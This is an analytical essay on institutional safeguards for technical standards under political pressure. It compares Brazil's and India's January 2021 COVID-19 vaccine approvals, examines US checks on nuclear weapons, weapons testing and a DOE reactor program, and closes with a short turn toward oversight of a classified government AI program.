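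## Brazil's and India's vaccine decisions in January 2021

The governments of Brazil and India both had a strong political interest in their regulators' COVID-19 vaccine decisions in January 2021. India's regulator approved the vaccine Covaxin before anyone knew whether it prevented illness, on the advice of a committee that met in private. Two weeks later, on January 17, the directors of Anvisa, Brazil's drug regulator, authorized two vaccines on live television. Brazil's president cannot dismiss these directors the way a US health secretary could dismiss a whole committee of vaccine advisers in one day.

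### How Brazilian law protects Anvisa's directors

Five directors run Anvisa and decide by majority vote. The president nominates them and the Senate approves them. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.848, de 25 de junho de 2019* (2019) limits each director to a single five-year term, so the president cannot reward a compliant director with reappointment. Directors lose their posts early only if they resign, if a court or disciplinary proceeding finds against them, or if they break certain rules, such as a ban on party politics and outside consulting. Under the same law, the agency is not subordinate to any ministry. In the United States, by contrast, the health secretary can sign an emergency authorization over the FDA's objections.

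Anvisa directors' terms are staggered so that, where possible, one ends each year. On that schedule, a president would need three years to choose a majority. Yet Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in January 2019, had nominated the whole board by the time it voted on the vaccines, according to Crusoé's *Áreas técnicas da Anvisa recomendam aprovação da Coronavac*. One of the five, Rômison Mota, was a substitute filling a vacancy and had worked at the agency for more than 15 years. The president picks substitutes from senior staff the board proposes. Staggered terms did not stop Bolsonaro from filling the board quickly, but he could not dismiss directors who later disappointed him.

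The board must hold its decision-making meetings in public and record them. It must normally post the agenda three working days ahead, though the head of the agency can waive this for urgent matters. The rule on public meetings does not cover decisions that involve classified documents.

### The quarrel over CoronaVac

The Chinese company Sinovac developed CoronaVac and tested it in Brazil with the Butantan Institute, which belongs to the state of São Paulo. The state's governor, João Doria, was a rival of Bolsonaro's and hoped to run for president in 2022. In October 2020 the federal health minister agreed to buy 46 million doses. Bolsonaro overruled him the next day and said that Brazilians would not be anyone's guinea pigs.

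In November Anvisa suspended the CoronaVac trial after a volunteer died, apparently by suicide. The agency let the trial resume two days later, but Bolsonaro had already celebrated the suspension as a victory over Doria. Critics suspected the agency of holding back a vaccine to please him. Its head, Antonio Barra Torres, a doctor and retired admiral, was a political ally of the president.

Fixed terms did not remedy that suspicion, because they protect a director who obeys the president as well as one who resists him. On October 23, two days after Bolsonaro canceled the purchase, an opposition senator introduced a bill to change the rules on removing directors (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 5012, de 2020*, 2020). According to Senator Beto Faro's report on the bill, it would let the Senate remove a director for a clear and unjustified failure to do the job. The Senate could also use that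 power against a director who refused to approve a popular but unproven drug.

By January 2021, President Bolsonaro's position had shifted. Deaths were rising, and hospitals in the Amazon city of Manaus had run out of oxygen. The federal government had signed a contract for CoronaVac on January 7, so his health ministry now needed the vaccine he had disparaged.

### The televised vote of January 17

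Butantan applied for emergency use of CoronaVac on the morning of January 8. That afternoon the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, a federal research body, applied for emergency use of the AstraZeneca vaccine, according to the vote written by Freitas (2021), the director responsible for both applications. Anvisa ruled on them together nine days later, on a Sunday.

The meeting lasted about five hours, and the state broadcaster and YouTube carried it. Anvisa's minutes, *Ata da Reunião Extraordinária da Dicol* (2021), list the four officials who presented the evidence and their qualifications. The officials covered the trial data, the statistics, the factory inspections and the plans for monitoring side effects. All three technical departments recommended authorization before any director voted. Meiruze Freitas then voted and gave her reasons, and the other four directors followed in turn.

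The directors had written criteria to apply. Alex Campos, for example, compared the applications with a resolution the board had adopted in December and with the agency's guide on emergency vaccines (Campos (2021)). CoronaVac's trial had found it about 50.4% effective against illness of any severity, just above the 50% that the FDA and other regulators asked for.

Congresso em Foco's *Anvisa aprova, por unanimidade, uso emergencial de vacinas* (2021) reported that afternoon that all five directors voted yes. They made the CoronaVac authorization conditional on a signed commitment from Butantan, which had not yet given the agency data on how long the immune response lasted. They limited the AstraZeneca authorization to two million doses. Barra Torres stressed that both authorizations were temporary and that people would sign consent forms before vaccination. Doria's government gave the first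 dose within minutes.

The order of events made it harder for directors to depart from the evidence. A director who wanted to refuse CoronaVac to please Bolsonaro would have had to contradict the agency's own scientists in front of a national audience and publish the reasons. The FDA's vaccine committee also meets in public, but it only advises, whereas the Brazilian officials on camera made the decision.

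Even so, the meeting was not a severe test, because both vaccines had results from large trials and both the president's ministry and his rival wanted approval.

### Two harder decisions for Anvisa

That spring, governments that wanted particular vaccines put the agency under more pressure. In February the federal health ministry had agreed to buy 20 million doses of India's Covaxin. On March 30 Anvisa listed several problems with how the manufacturer made it, according to The Wire. The agency later approved imports under restrictions, after its directors had delayed a vaccine that the president's own government had ordered.

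In April a group of states, most of them in the northeast, asked to import Sputnik V, which Russia had approved before large-scale trials. Brazil was in the deadliest month of its epidemic, and *The Lancet* had published an interim result of 91.6% efficacy. Anvisa's directors unanimously rejected the request on April 26.

Sputnik V uses adenoviruses, common cold viruses altered so that they cannot multiply, to carry its instructions into the body's cells. Anvisa's staff said that the developer's documents showed that batches of the vaccine contained viruses still able to multiply, which could be dangerous for people with weak immune systems. They also found gaps in the evidence on safety, quality and efficacy, and said that inspectors in Russia had not been allowed into the institute that developed the vaccine.

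The developer denied that its vaccine contained such viruses, called the refusal political and threatened to sue for defamation. It pointed to an annual report in which the US health department claimed to have persuaded Brazil to reject the Russian vaccine. Anvisa answered that it had relied on the developer's own documents and had not tested samples. The American claim gives some reason to suspect political influence, but the staff's objections were specific and public, so the developer could have rebutted them with data. In June the board allowed limited imports under strict conditions.

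People may have died because of the refusal if the vaccine was as good as the published result suggested. Anvisa kept to its standard, but that standard may not have been right for a country where thousands of people were dying each day.

The fixed terms mattered most at the end of 2021, when Anvisa authorized Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. Bolsonaro said he wanted to publish the names of the officials responsible, although the agency had already reported death threats over the issue, and later asked what interests lay behind its decision. Barra Torres publicly challenged him to order an investigation or retract the remark. A US president could have fired an FDA commissioner the same day for doing that, but Barra Torres stayed until his term ended in 2024. Public deliberation also has a drawback, since naming the scientists behind a decision makes it easier to threaten them.

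### How India approved Covaxin

In India, the drugs controller general approves vaccines and heads the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), which is part of the health ministry. For COVID-19 products, the drugs controller, V. G. Somani, took advice from a Subject Expert Committee of specialists in fields such as immunology and pediatrics.

Bharat Biotech, a company in Hyderabad, had developed Covaxin with the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body. The Council received a 5% royalty on sales, according to The Wire. In July 2020 its head had written to the hospitals running the trials, saying he wanted the vaccine ready for the public by August 15, India's Independence Day. Scientists called the target impossible.

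The committee at first resisted. On December 9 it asked the company for safety and efficacy data from its phase 3 trial, according to CDSCO's *Recommendations of the SEC meeting to examine COVID-19 related proposal* (2020). The company returned on January 1 with evidence of a strong immune response and no safety problems so far among about 22,000 of the 25,800 volunteers planned for the trial. In its minutes, published by CDSCO (2021), the committee wrote that "efficacy is yet to be demonstrated". It suggested that the company recruit volunteers faster and analyze its early efficacy results before the committee considered approval again.

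The committee met again on January 2 and recommended approval. Somani announced the approval on January 3 and refused to take questions, according to Michigan Public (2021). DW reported that the regulator released the committee's recommendations two days later, so the public learned of the January 1 request only after the approval.

Officials gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that Covaxin might work against new variants, because it contains the whole killed virus and so exposes the immune system to more than one viral protein. This cannot explain the change, because the committee had already noted that potential on January 1, when it still wanted efficacy data. The second was a study in which researchers vaccinated monkeys and then exposed them to the virus. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Mandatory Protocols for Vaccine Approval* (2021), a reply to parliament,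 cites the study, but the January 1 minutes do not mention it. Results in monkeys are useful evidence, but they are not the efficacy data the committee had asked for.

The same committee had handled AstraZeneca's vaccine, sold in India as Covishield, more cautiously. In December it asked for more data and for the British regulator's decision, although the manufacturer already had efficacy results from trials abroad. It recommended approval on January 1, two days after Britain authorized the vaccine. India therefore approved a vaccine without efficacy data even though it had another vaccine with such data.

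### What "clinical trial mode" meant

The approval allowed restricted use "in clinical trial mode", a term Indian regulators had never used before, according to The Wire. When Somani announced the approval, nobody outside the agency seemed to know what this mode involved. Malini Aisola of the All India Drug Action Network, a health watchdog, told Michigan Public that "we actually have no idea what this means".

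The committee settled the details on January 12, four days before vaccinations began. CDSCO described a plan in which recipients would sign a consent form and get a factsheet and a form for reporting side effects. An ethics committee of the Indian Council of Medical Research, the vaccine's co-developer, had approved the plan on January 11. The company also had to send the regulator safety reports every 15 days for two months and monthly after that.

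These measures could help to detect side effects, but only the separate phase 3 trial could measure Covaxin's efficacy, because the vaccination campaign had no placebo group. Brazil also expected recipients to sign consent forms, but it already had efficacy results for both of its vaccines.

The regulator dropped the condition on March 11, after reviewing interim efficacy data, according to The Hindu.

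### Why the later result does not settle the question

Covaxin's phase 3 trial later found the vaccine 77.8% effective against symptomatic illness and 93.4% effective against severe disease, Gavi reported. The World Health Organization listed it for emergency use in November 2021, and India had given about 360 million doses by late 2022.

A regulatory standard concerns the evidence an agency has when it decides. In September 2020 India's regulator advised manufacturers that a COVID-19 vaccine should show at least 50% efficacy in a phase 3 trial, but on January 2, 2021, Covaxin had no phase 3 efficacy results. Officials could not yet know whether it would produce plenty of antibodies but protect poorly. A vaccine from the German company CureVac produced antibodies in early trials, but its main trial in 2021 found it only about 48% effective. A regulator that approves every promising vaccine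 before the efficacy results will sometimes be right by luck, but it will also give some weak vaccines to millions of people.

India's officials still had a serious argument for accepting less evidence. The immune response was strong, the safety data covered many thousands of people, and a severe second wave arrived that April. A regulator could reasonably lower its standard in such an emergency, but the decision would have been easier to defend if the agency had announced the lower standard beforehand and applied it to every company.

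The early approval also brought Covaxin forward by only about two months, since interim efficacy results came in March. During those weeks, the rollout was limited more by a lack of willing recipients than by a lack of vaccine. Fortune (2021) reported in March that problems with the booking app and reluctance to take Covaxin had slowed the rollout. Prime Minister Narendra Modi took Covaxin himself on March 1. Fortune (2021) later linked the hesitancy to the decision to approve the vaccine before final-stage trials had finished.

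Despite Covaxin's efficacy, the WHO suspended its supply through UN agencies in April 2022 after inspectors found manufacturing deficiencies, according to Deccan Herald.

### The evidence of political pressure in India

People immediately suspected political pressure. *Covid-19* (2021), published in the *BMJ* on January 7, reported speculation that India's regulators had given in to a government that wanted an Indian vaccine alongside foreign ones. Nobody has published evidence for this comparable to the emails and text messages that document the White House's pressure on the FDA.

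According to Rediff's *Take a Covaxin shot?* (2022), a November 2022 investigation by the American health news site STAT found that regulators had endorsed Covaxin despite changes to the trial protocols and discrepancies in the number of participants. In one case, the protocol listed 402 people receiving a first dose, but the published paper listed 375. The trial investigators had also dropped the placebo group from the phase 2 trial. Krishna Mohan, a director of Bharat Biotech, told STAT that the company had faced criticism for being late, and that some of the pressure was political and some scientific.

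Mohan was describing pressure on the company while it was developing the vaccine. He did not say that anyone had pressured Somani or the expert committee in January 2021. The health ministry called the reports "misleading" and "fallacious" and said the regulator had followed scientific norms. The company said the pressure had been "all internal".

The denials differ on which data supported the move to phase 3. The company said it had relied on phase 1 data and animal studies. In December 2022 the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament, in *Anomalies in Covaxin Vaccine Trials* (2022), that the company had presented data from phases 1 and 2 before receiving permission for the phase 3 trial in October 2020. Both statements could be true if the phase 2 data were only preliminary, but neither the company nor the ministry has explained the difference.

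The government also had enough influence to get its way without giving an order. It employed the drugs controller, had helped to develop the vaccine and would earn royalties from it, so an official in Somani's position could have known what his superiors wanted without being told.

### What differed, and what two cases cannot prove

| | Brazil, January 17 | India, January 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Five directors, by majority | The drugs controller, advised by a committee |
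| Protection from removal | Fixed terms, with narrow legal grounds for ending them | An official within the health ministry, without comparable terms |
| Efficacy data | Available for both vaccines | Available for Covishield only |
| Discussion | Broadcast live | Private |
| When outsiders could see the advice | Before the vote | Two days after the announcement |

The timing of disclosure probably mattered more than the amount. India published its committee's minutes, and without them nobody outside would know that the experts had changed their advice overnight. If the minutes had been public on January 1, Somani would have had to explain, before approving the vaccine, what new evidence had arrived. They appeared only after he had approved it, so critics could only complain about a decision already made.

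The committee's members were also harder to hold to account. The health ministry did not name all ten until March 23, in reply to an opposition member of parliament, according to Science Chronicle's *Health Ministry reveals the names of SEC members for COVID-19 vaccine approval* (2021). Until then, outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest or ask them why they had changed their minds. Anonymity might have helped an expert resist the government without attracting public abuse, but it also meant nobody would notice if one gave in.

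These two cases cannot show that fixed terms or television cameras cause regulators to hold their standards, because the countries differed in too many ways and the agencies faced different questions. The Indian committee asked for efficacy data twice even though it met in private, and Anvisa came under suspicion in November 2020 despite its protections. No one asked Anvisa's directors that January to approve a vaccine with no efficacy result because the president wanted it, so their vote does not show what they would have done in Somani's place.

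## Independent checks on nuclear and weapons programs in the United States

Anvisa's directors could explain their votes on live television because little in a vaccine application has to stay secret. Officials who evaluate nuclear warheads or new fighter jets can say far less in public, because an enemy could exploit the faults they describe. Congress has instead relied on people with security clearances who must report what they find to someone outside their own organization.

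The United States has set up three independent checks on its nuclear and weapons programs: yearly letters from the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories, a safety board for nuclear weapons sites, and a Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing. The Energy Department's program to start up new reactors by July 4, 2026 had no comparable outside check. The department both wrote and applied the safety rules, and the president had told it to aim for that date.

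| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who sees the evidence | What it can refuse | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory directors' letters | The contractors that run the laboratories, with the Energy Department's approval | Cleared experts at all three laboratories | To vouch for a weapon | The president and Congress, in secret |
| Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Board members and cleared staff | Nothing, because it only recommends | The energy secretary and the public |
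| Pentagon test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | Staff with access to test data | To approve a test plan | The defense secretary and Congress, and the public until July 2026 |
| Reactor program | The energy secretary and the department's managers | Department reviewers and the companies | To approve a reactor's safety case, under the secretary's authority | The department itself |

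### The laboratory directors' letters

The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories design and maintain American nuclear warheads. The United States last set off a nuclear test explosion in 1992, so the laboratories' scientists assess aging warheads by taking some apart, running experiments and comparing the results with data from old tests. Each year the three laboratory directors must report on every type of weapon they are responsible for. The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, must also report.

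Congress made these annual assessments a legal duty in 2002. The provision was long section 2525 of title 50, until the defense act for fiscal 2026 moved it to title 10. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires the directors to send their reports by December 1 to the energy secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Pentagon and the Energy Department. By February 1 the energy and defense secretaries must pass each report to the president "without change", though they may attach comments and their own conclusions. The president must forward everything to Congress by March 15 and may add comments.

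Suppose a director concludes that a corroding part has made one type of warhead unreliable, and the energy secretary, who has just told Congress that the stockpile is sound, disagrees. The secretary can write a rebuttal but cannot lawfully edit the report. The president and the congressional committees then receive both documents and can ask the two officials why they differ. If the president does not forward the reports in time, the directors and the commander must brief the defense committees themselves by March 30, so the White House cannot lawfully hide an unwelcome finding from Congress by withholding the report.

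The directors must also state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, which test and why nothing else would settle the matter. A president's preferred answer would depend on whether they wanted to resume testing or keep the moratorium. Because the law requires an answer every year, directors cannot avoid the question when it becomes politically awkward.

Each laboratory director must set up at least one "red team", with experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The work requires security clearances, and the other laboratories have people with the same training and some professional rivalry. Another provision of the U.S. Code calls for each laboratory to have "full and complete access to all weapons data" for this purpose. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Energy Department's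 weapons program, may also set up teams from one design laboratory to do separate calculations and experiments on the other's warheads.

A red team's dissent reaches the president only through the director it criticizes, who must include a "concise summary" of the team's findings in the report and discuss them. The director could probably describe a serious objection mildly without breaking the law, though leaving it out would be illegal.

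The laboratory directors' independence is limited. They work for contractors that run the laboratories for the Energy Department, and the department can decline to renew a contract. They have neither fixed terms nor the appeal rights of career civil servants. Their strongest protections are probably the difficulty of replacing them and the embarrassment of explaining to Congress why a director left after an unfavorable report.

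Nobody outside government can check whether the letters have worked, because the law requires the reports to Congress to be in classified form only. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, a staff member says that every year the laboratory can give national leaders confidence in the stockpile. These yearly assurances could mean that the warheads are in good condition or that directors are reluctant to report bad news. The public cannot tell whether any secretary has contested a report or whether the letters have lost influence over time.

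The directors must report anything that impairs their ability to judge the weapons. If a secretary cut the budget for inspections, a director would have to tell Congress that the assessment had become less reliable.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Workers at the Energy Department's weapons sites handle plutonium, high explosives and old radioactive waste. The department sets the safety rules for these sites, and its contractors do the work. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the president and the energy secretary an independent opinion on whether the sites protect workers and the public. The board has five seats, and its staff hold security clearances.

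The Board can issue formal recommendations, but it cannot fine a contractor or close a building. It must publish each recommendation without any classified details, and the secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. A secretary who rejects one must consider any reply from the Board and report the final decision to Congress, so the secretary cannot refuse the Board's advice in private. Most of this advice can be public because describing a safety problem, such as ventilation that might fail in a fire, does not reveal how to build a weapon.

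In May 2018 the Energy Department narrowed the Board's access through its internal Order 140.1. The department defined public safety as the safety of people beyond a site's boundary, which left out the workers inside. Its officials could withhold documents they considered part of internal deliberations, and contractors needed the department's agreement before giving the Board information. The department said the order was meant to clarify roles. Board members objected that the law gave them broader access, and Congress sided with them in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The department issued a revised order in 2020.

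The Board must now tell Congress every six months which written requests for information the secretary has denied. In its January 6, 2026 report, the Board listed no formal denials but raised concerns about late responses and requests for access (DNFSB, 2026). A department that never formally refuses a request can still delay its answer until the information is out of date. Because the Board also reported the delays, Congress at least knows about them.

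Vacancies have done more lasting damage than the 2018 order. The Board first lost its quorum of three in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it when Patricia Lee joined in 2024. It lost the quorum again when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired at the end of January 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *With Connery departure, DNFSB slips to 2 members, loses quorum*, 2025). Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left when his term ended on October 18, 2025. Lee has been the only member since then (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025).

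Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board used to be able to stay after their terms expired until someone replaced them. Congress ended that in most cases with the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The change stopped presidents from keeping members on indefinitely without a new Senate vote, but it also lets a president empty the Board by not nominating anyone as terms expire.

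After a year without a quorum, the Board can offer the department only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. Early in 2026, it lost the power to make the secretary respond to its recommendations, which the secretary had always been free to reject.

Lee and the staff have kept working. On April 22, 2026, the DNFSB sent Energy Secretary Chris Wright a letter about the previous autumn's government shutdown. Lee's was the only name on the letterhead. During the shutdown, the department had sent most of the NNSA's federal employees home while its contractors continued nuclear operations, which the Board's staff kept monitoring. The letter is public, but Wright can ignore it more easily than a formal recommendation.

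### The Pentagon's test office

The armed services both buy weapons and test them. A program's managers want it to succeed, so they have reason to test it under easy conditions. After failures such as that of the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

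The president appoints the director of operational test and evaluation from civilian life with the Senate's consent. The president can also remove the director but must then give both houses of Congress the reasons, according to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. Operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the director approves it in writing, according to the U.S. Code. The program cannot go beyond low-rate production, the limited early stage, until that testing is complete.

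A director can thus hold up a program whose test plan is too easy. After the tests, the director can report that the weapon performed badly but cannot stop the Pentagon from buying it.

In February 2024, the office reported serious shortcomings in the F-35 fighter, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon still approved full-rate production the next month. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 of the jets under the label of low-rate production, so the legal limit had done little to restrict production. The office's assessment became public, with parts blacked out, only after the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

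Congress has used the office's findings when deciding how much to spend on a weapon, and has sometimes expanded the office's powers. In 1986 it put the office in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether the crew would survive. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

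#### The staff cut of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

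The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth cut the number to 30. It had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office also reduced the list of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It removed some programs because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

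GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee even the shorter list of programs. The "action officers" who follow individual programs told GAO that they had more programs than before, some in fields they did not know. They had an interest in saying so, because they had lost colleagues and might lose their own jobs. But GAO also found problems that did not depend on their opinion. After Hegseth ended the office's contractor support, staff had trouble for about two months getting test data that a contractor kept for them. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can work on classified programs.

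The remaining staff have less standing within the Pentagon. Deputy directors used to hold a civilian rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them in arguments with the officers who run weapons programs. The office eliminated those posts and gave the deputies' duties to lower-ranking staff who also had their own programs to follow, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

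Hegseth defended accepting less scrutiny that November when he announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a better weapon also face danger. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's work, and nobody has confirmed a case in which troops received a faulty weapon because of the cuts. But the Pentagon has not published an analysis showing which reviews it could do without. Congress ordered a report on the effects within 60 days of its 2026 spending law, and the office had not delivered it by May.

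The law on operational testing did not change, but a program can still avoid much of that testing by taking the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and weapons that the services want to field quickly. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such efforts. The action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid testing. Highly sensitive classified programs can also escape the office's oversight, because the legal definition of a major program excludes them. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require some oversight of both kinds of program.

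Congress tried to restore the office's resources in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which required the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and other members of the armed services committees argued in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not complying.

#### The missing reports

On July 30, 2026, the office restricted access to 25 years of its annual reports, which are unclassified summaries of how major weapons were performing. The reports had been public, but readers now need a Pentagon identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Amy Henninger, who became director in March, had promised at her Senate hearing the year before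 to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable in principle, since many harmless facts can together reveal a weakness. But it is a much less convincing reason to withdraw reports that had been public for up to 25 years, which foreign governments have surely copied. The withdrawal was also careless because, according to POGO, anyone with the direct links could still open the reports on the Pentagon's website on August 17.

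Earlier officials had also limited what the public could read. The Pentagon briefly removed the reports after the September 11, 2001, attacks, though it still gave journalists printed copies. Under Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, it decided to put less detail in the public version, and Warren objected then too, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*.

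The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of the report with no restrictions on sharing. Members can therefore still publish the findings, as long as the office keeps writing reports and has enough staff to produce significant findings.

### The reactors due by July 4, 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors in a new pilot program, "with the goal of achieving criticality" in each by July 4, 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. A reactor reaches criticality when its chain reaction can sustain itself. Research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts, according to Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear energy office under Biden.

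The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally regulates commercial reactors, in largely public proceedings. The Energy Department regulates its own reactors, which had been a few research and weapons reactors on government land. A pilot program extended the department's authority to designs that private companies wanted to sell, including reactors outside the department's laboratories. In June 2025 Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told company executives that "our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier".

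#### Rules that the companies saw first

Many of the department's safety requirements are in internal "orders", which it can change without asking for public comment. It had always published these orders, but in autumn and winter 2025 it rewrote more than a dozen and gave the new versions to the companies in the program, not to the public. National Public Radio (NPR) obtained copies, which Brumfiel (2026) compared with the old versions in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*.

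The department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It had replaced seven security directives, totaling over 500 pages, with a single 23-page order, and had dropped the requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. Under the old rules, operators could discharge radioactive material into public sewers only in a few listed circumstances, whereas the new order said only that such discharges "should be avoided". Workers could receive more radiation than before without triggering an official accident investigation.

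The department also removed the ALARA principle, which required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they were already below the legal limit. The change has supporters outside the administration. Huff said that managers had often applied ALARA too strictly and that it was worth reconsidering, though she wanted a public discussion. In a January 2026 memo, Wright approved ending it, partly to reduce the burden on industry and partly on scientific grounds. But Brumfiel found that staff had begun taking it out of the orders as early as August 2025.

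The changes in wording are better evidence about safety than the page count, because a rule's length doesn't show how strict it is. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, pointed out that replacing "must" with "should be" loosens a rule. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump had fired, doubted that the cuts would save much time, because companies would find it harder to know what the department expected.

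The reviewers applying the new orders were also exposed to pressure. About 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs. Each company had a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, and the team's members reported directly to the energy secretary. Nobody has published an example of such a team overruling a reviewer. But a reviewer who found a problem would have known that the secretary's staff were following the case and that the president had set the date.

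The department defended itself in general terms, with a spokesperson telling NPR in December that it was "committed to the highest standards of safety". It did not reply to questions about the rewritten orders before Brumfiel's article appeared on January 28.

About four weeks later, the department put the orders online in response to NPR's freedom of information request. It told NPR that it had recently finished making them public "to ensure broad public access", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*. Michigan Public reported that the public had not known the rewritten rules existed until NPR obtained them. The press coverage did not restore the old standard.

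In January 2026 the department proposed to exempt the reactor program from certain worker safety standards, such as those for welding and breathing equipment. Because these standards were federal regulations and not internal orders, the law required the department to publish the proposal before adopting it. The same officials, working toward the same date, did not disclose their changes to the internal orders.

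#### What happened by the date

Four reactors reached criticality in time. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 did so in Idaho on June 4, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 in Utah on June 18, and Deployable Energy's Unity on June 30. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on June 30 that it had met the president's goal. Aalo Atomics' reactor started its chain reaction at 12:20 a.m. on July 4, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026).

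Trump's order called for three reactors under the pilot program, but Unity belonged to a different department initiative. If only pilot reactors count, the department met the goal with Aalo's reactor, 20 minutes into the day. Wright counted all four, including Unity, and said the department had "surpassed that ask".

Aalo's, Deployable's and Valar's reactors all reached criticality, but only at zero power, where the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no energy. Valar had said in May that it was aiming for power operations by July 4, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). A reactor at zero power makes very little heat and builds up very little radioactive waste, so reaching this stage hardly tested the cooling, shielding and emergency arrangements that matter most in an accident.

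Supporters answer that engineers should work this way. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that past nuclear projects often failed because companies went straight from paper designs to full-size commercial plants, and that small test reactors reveal problems while they are cheap to fix. Though favorable, it acknowledges that the department picked July 4 for effect. Aalo still needs NRC approval to sell its reactor for commercial use, so the department's looser rules have not replaced the commercial standard.

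The evidence on the first two of the four questions set out at the beginning is unusually clear in this case. The president's order documents the pressure, and the old and new texts show that the department lowered its requirements. Nobody has shown that the reactors are unsafe as a result, and finding out would take years of operation at full power.

### Which protections still work in secret

A named person's signature still protects standards in a classified program, because the signer must answer to the few people who can read the document. A laboratory director who vouches for a type of warhead knows that other experts will take some of those warheads apart the next year and may find a fault. By contrast, no official had to certify publicly that the 23-page security order protected nuclear material as well as the 500 pages it replaced. A signature protects less when the signer can lose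 a job for refusing to sign, as the directors probably could.

A legal duty to report also withstands political pressure if Congress words it tightly. The directors' reports are due on fixed dates, the secretaries may not change the text, and the directors must brief Congress in person if the president misses the deadline. The Pentagon test office had a deadline for its report on the staff cuts, but the law did not require anyone else to act when the deadline passed. The Energy Department published its proposed changes to worker safety because the law required it to.

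The report then needs a reader whom the secretary cannot dismiss. Congress is the obvious one, but its interest varies. Senator Warren and her colleagues asked Hegseth 26 questions about the test office, but as members of the minority party they could not subpoena him on their own if he ignored them. Experts at a rival laboratory understand the physics and may read the report more closely than a busy committee. Reporters and watchdog groups are poor substitutes when a program is truly secret. The government could lawfully give a watchdog group part of the F-35 assessment and post the reactor orders online after NPR asked for them, but the directors' letters go to Congress only in classified form.

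These protections work only if someone holds the post and has the staff to do the job. Hegseth needed a signed memo to shrink the test office, and reporters published it the next day. The Safety Board lost its formal powers without any order, because nobody filled its empty seats. Congress could reduce that risk by letting members serve until their successors arrive, as it did before the 2020 act.

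## Which protections a classified government AI program could use

Over several decades, Congress has passed laws to protect the people who assess American warheads and test new weapons, though officials have found ways around some of these laws. No comparable law covers AI. The United States has no publicly known classified program to build a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its day). But advisers to Congress have proposed one, and a government office already tests private companies' models without publishing the results.

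The buffers that protected vaccine standards all relied to some degree on outsiders who could read the evidence or at least learn that officials disagreed about it. In a classified program, only people with a security clearance and a need to know can do either, so each buffer would need a substitute.

### What exists so far

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their suppliers, which obliges firms to fill rated orders before others. The recommendation did not include independent review of the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted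 such a project that June in *Situational Awareness* and expected the government's ordinary checks and balances to control it.

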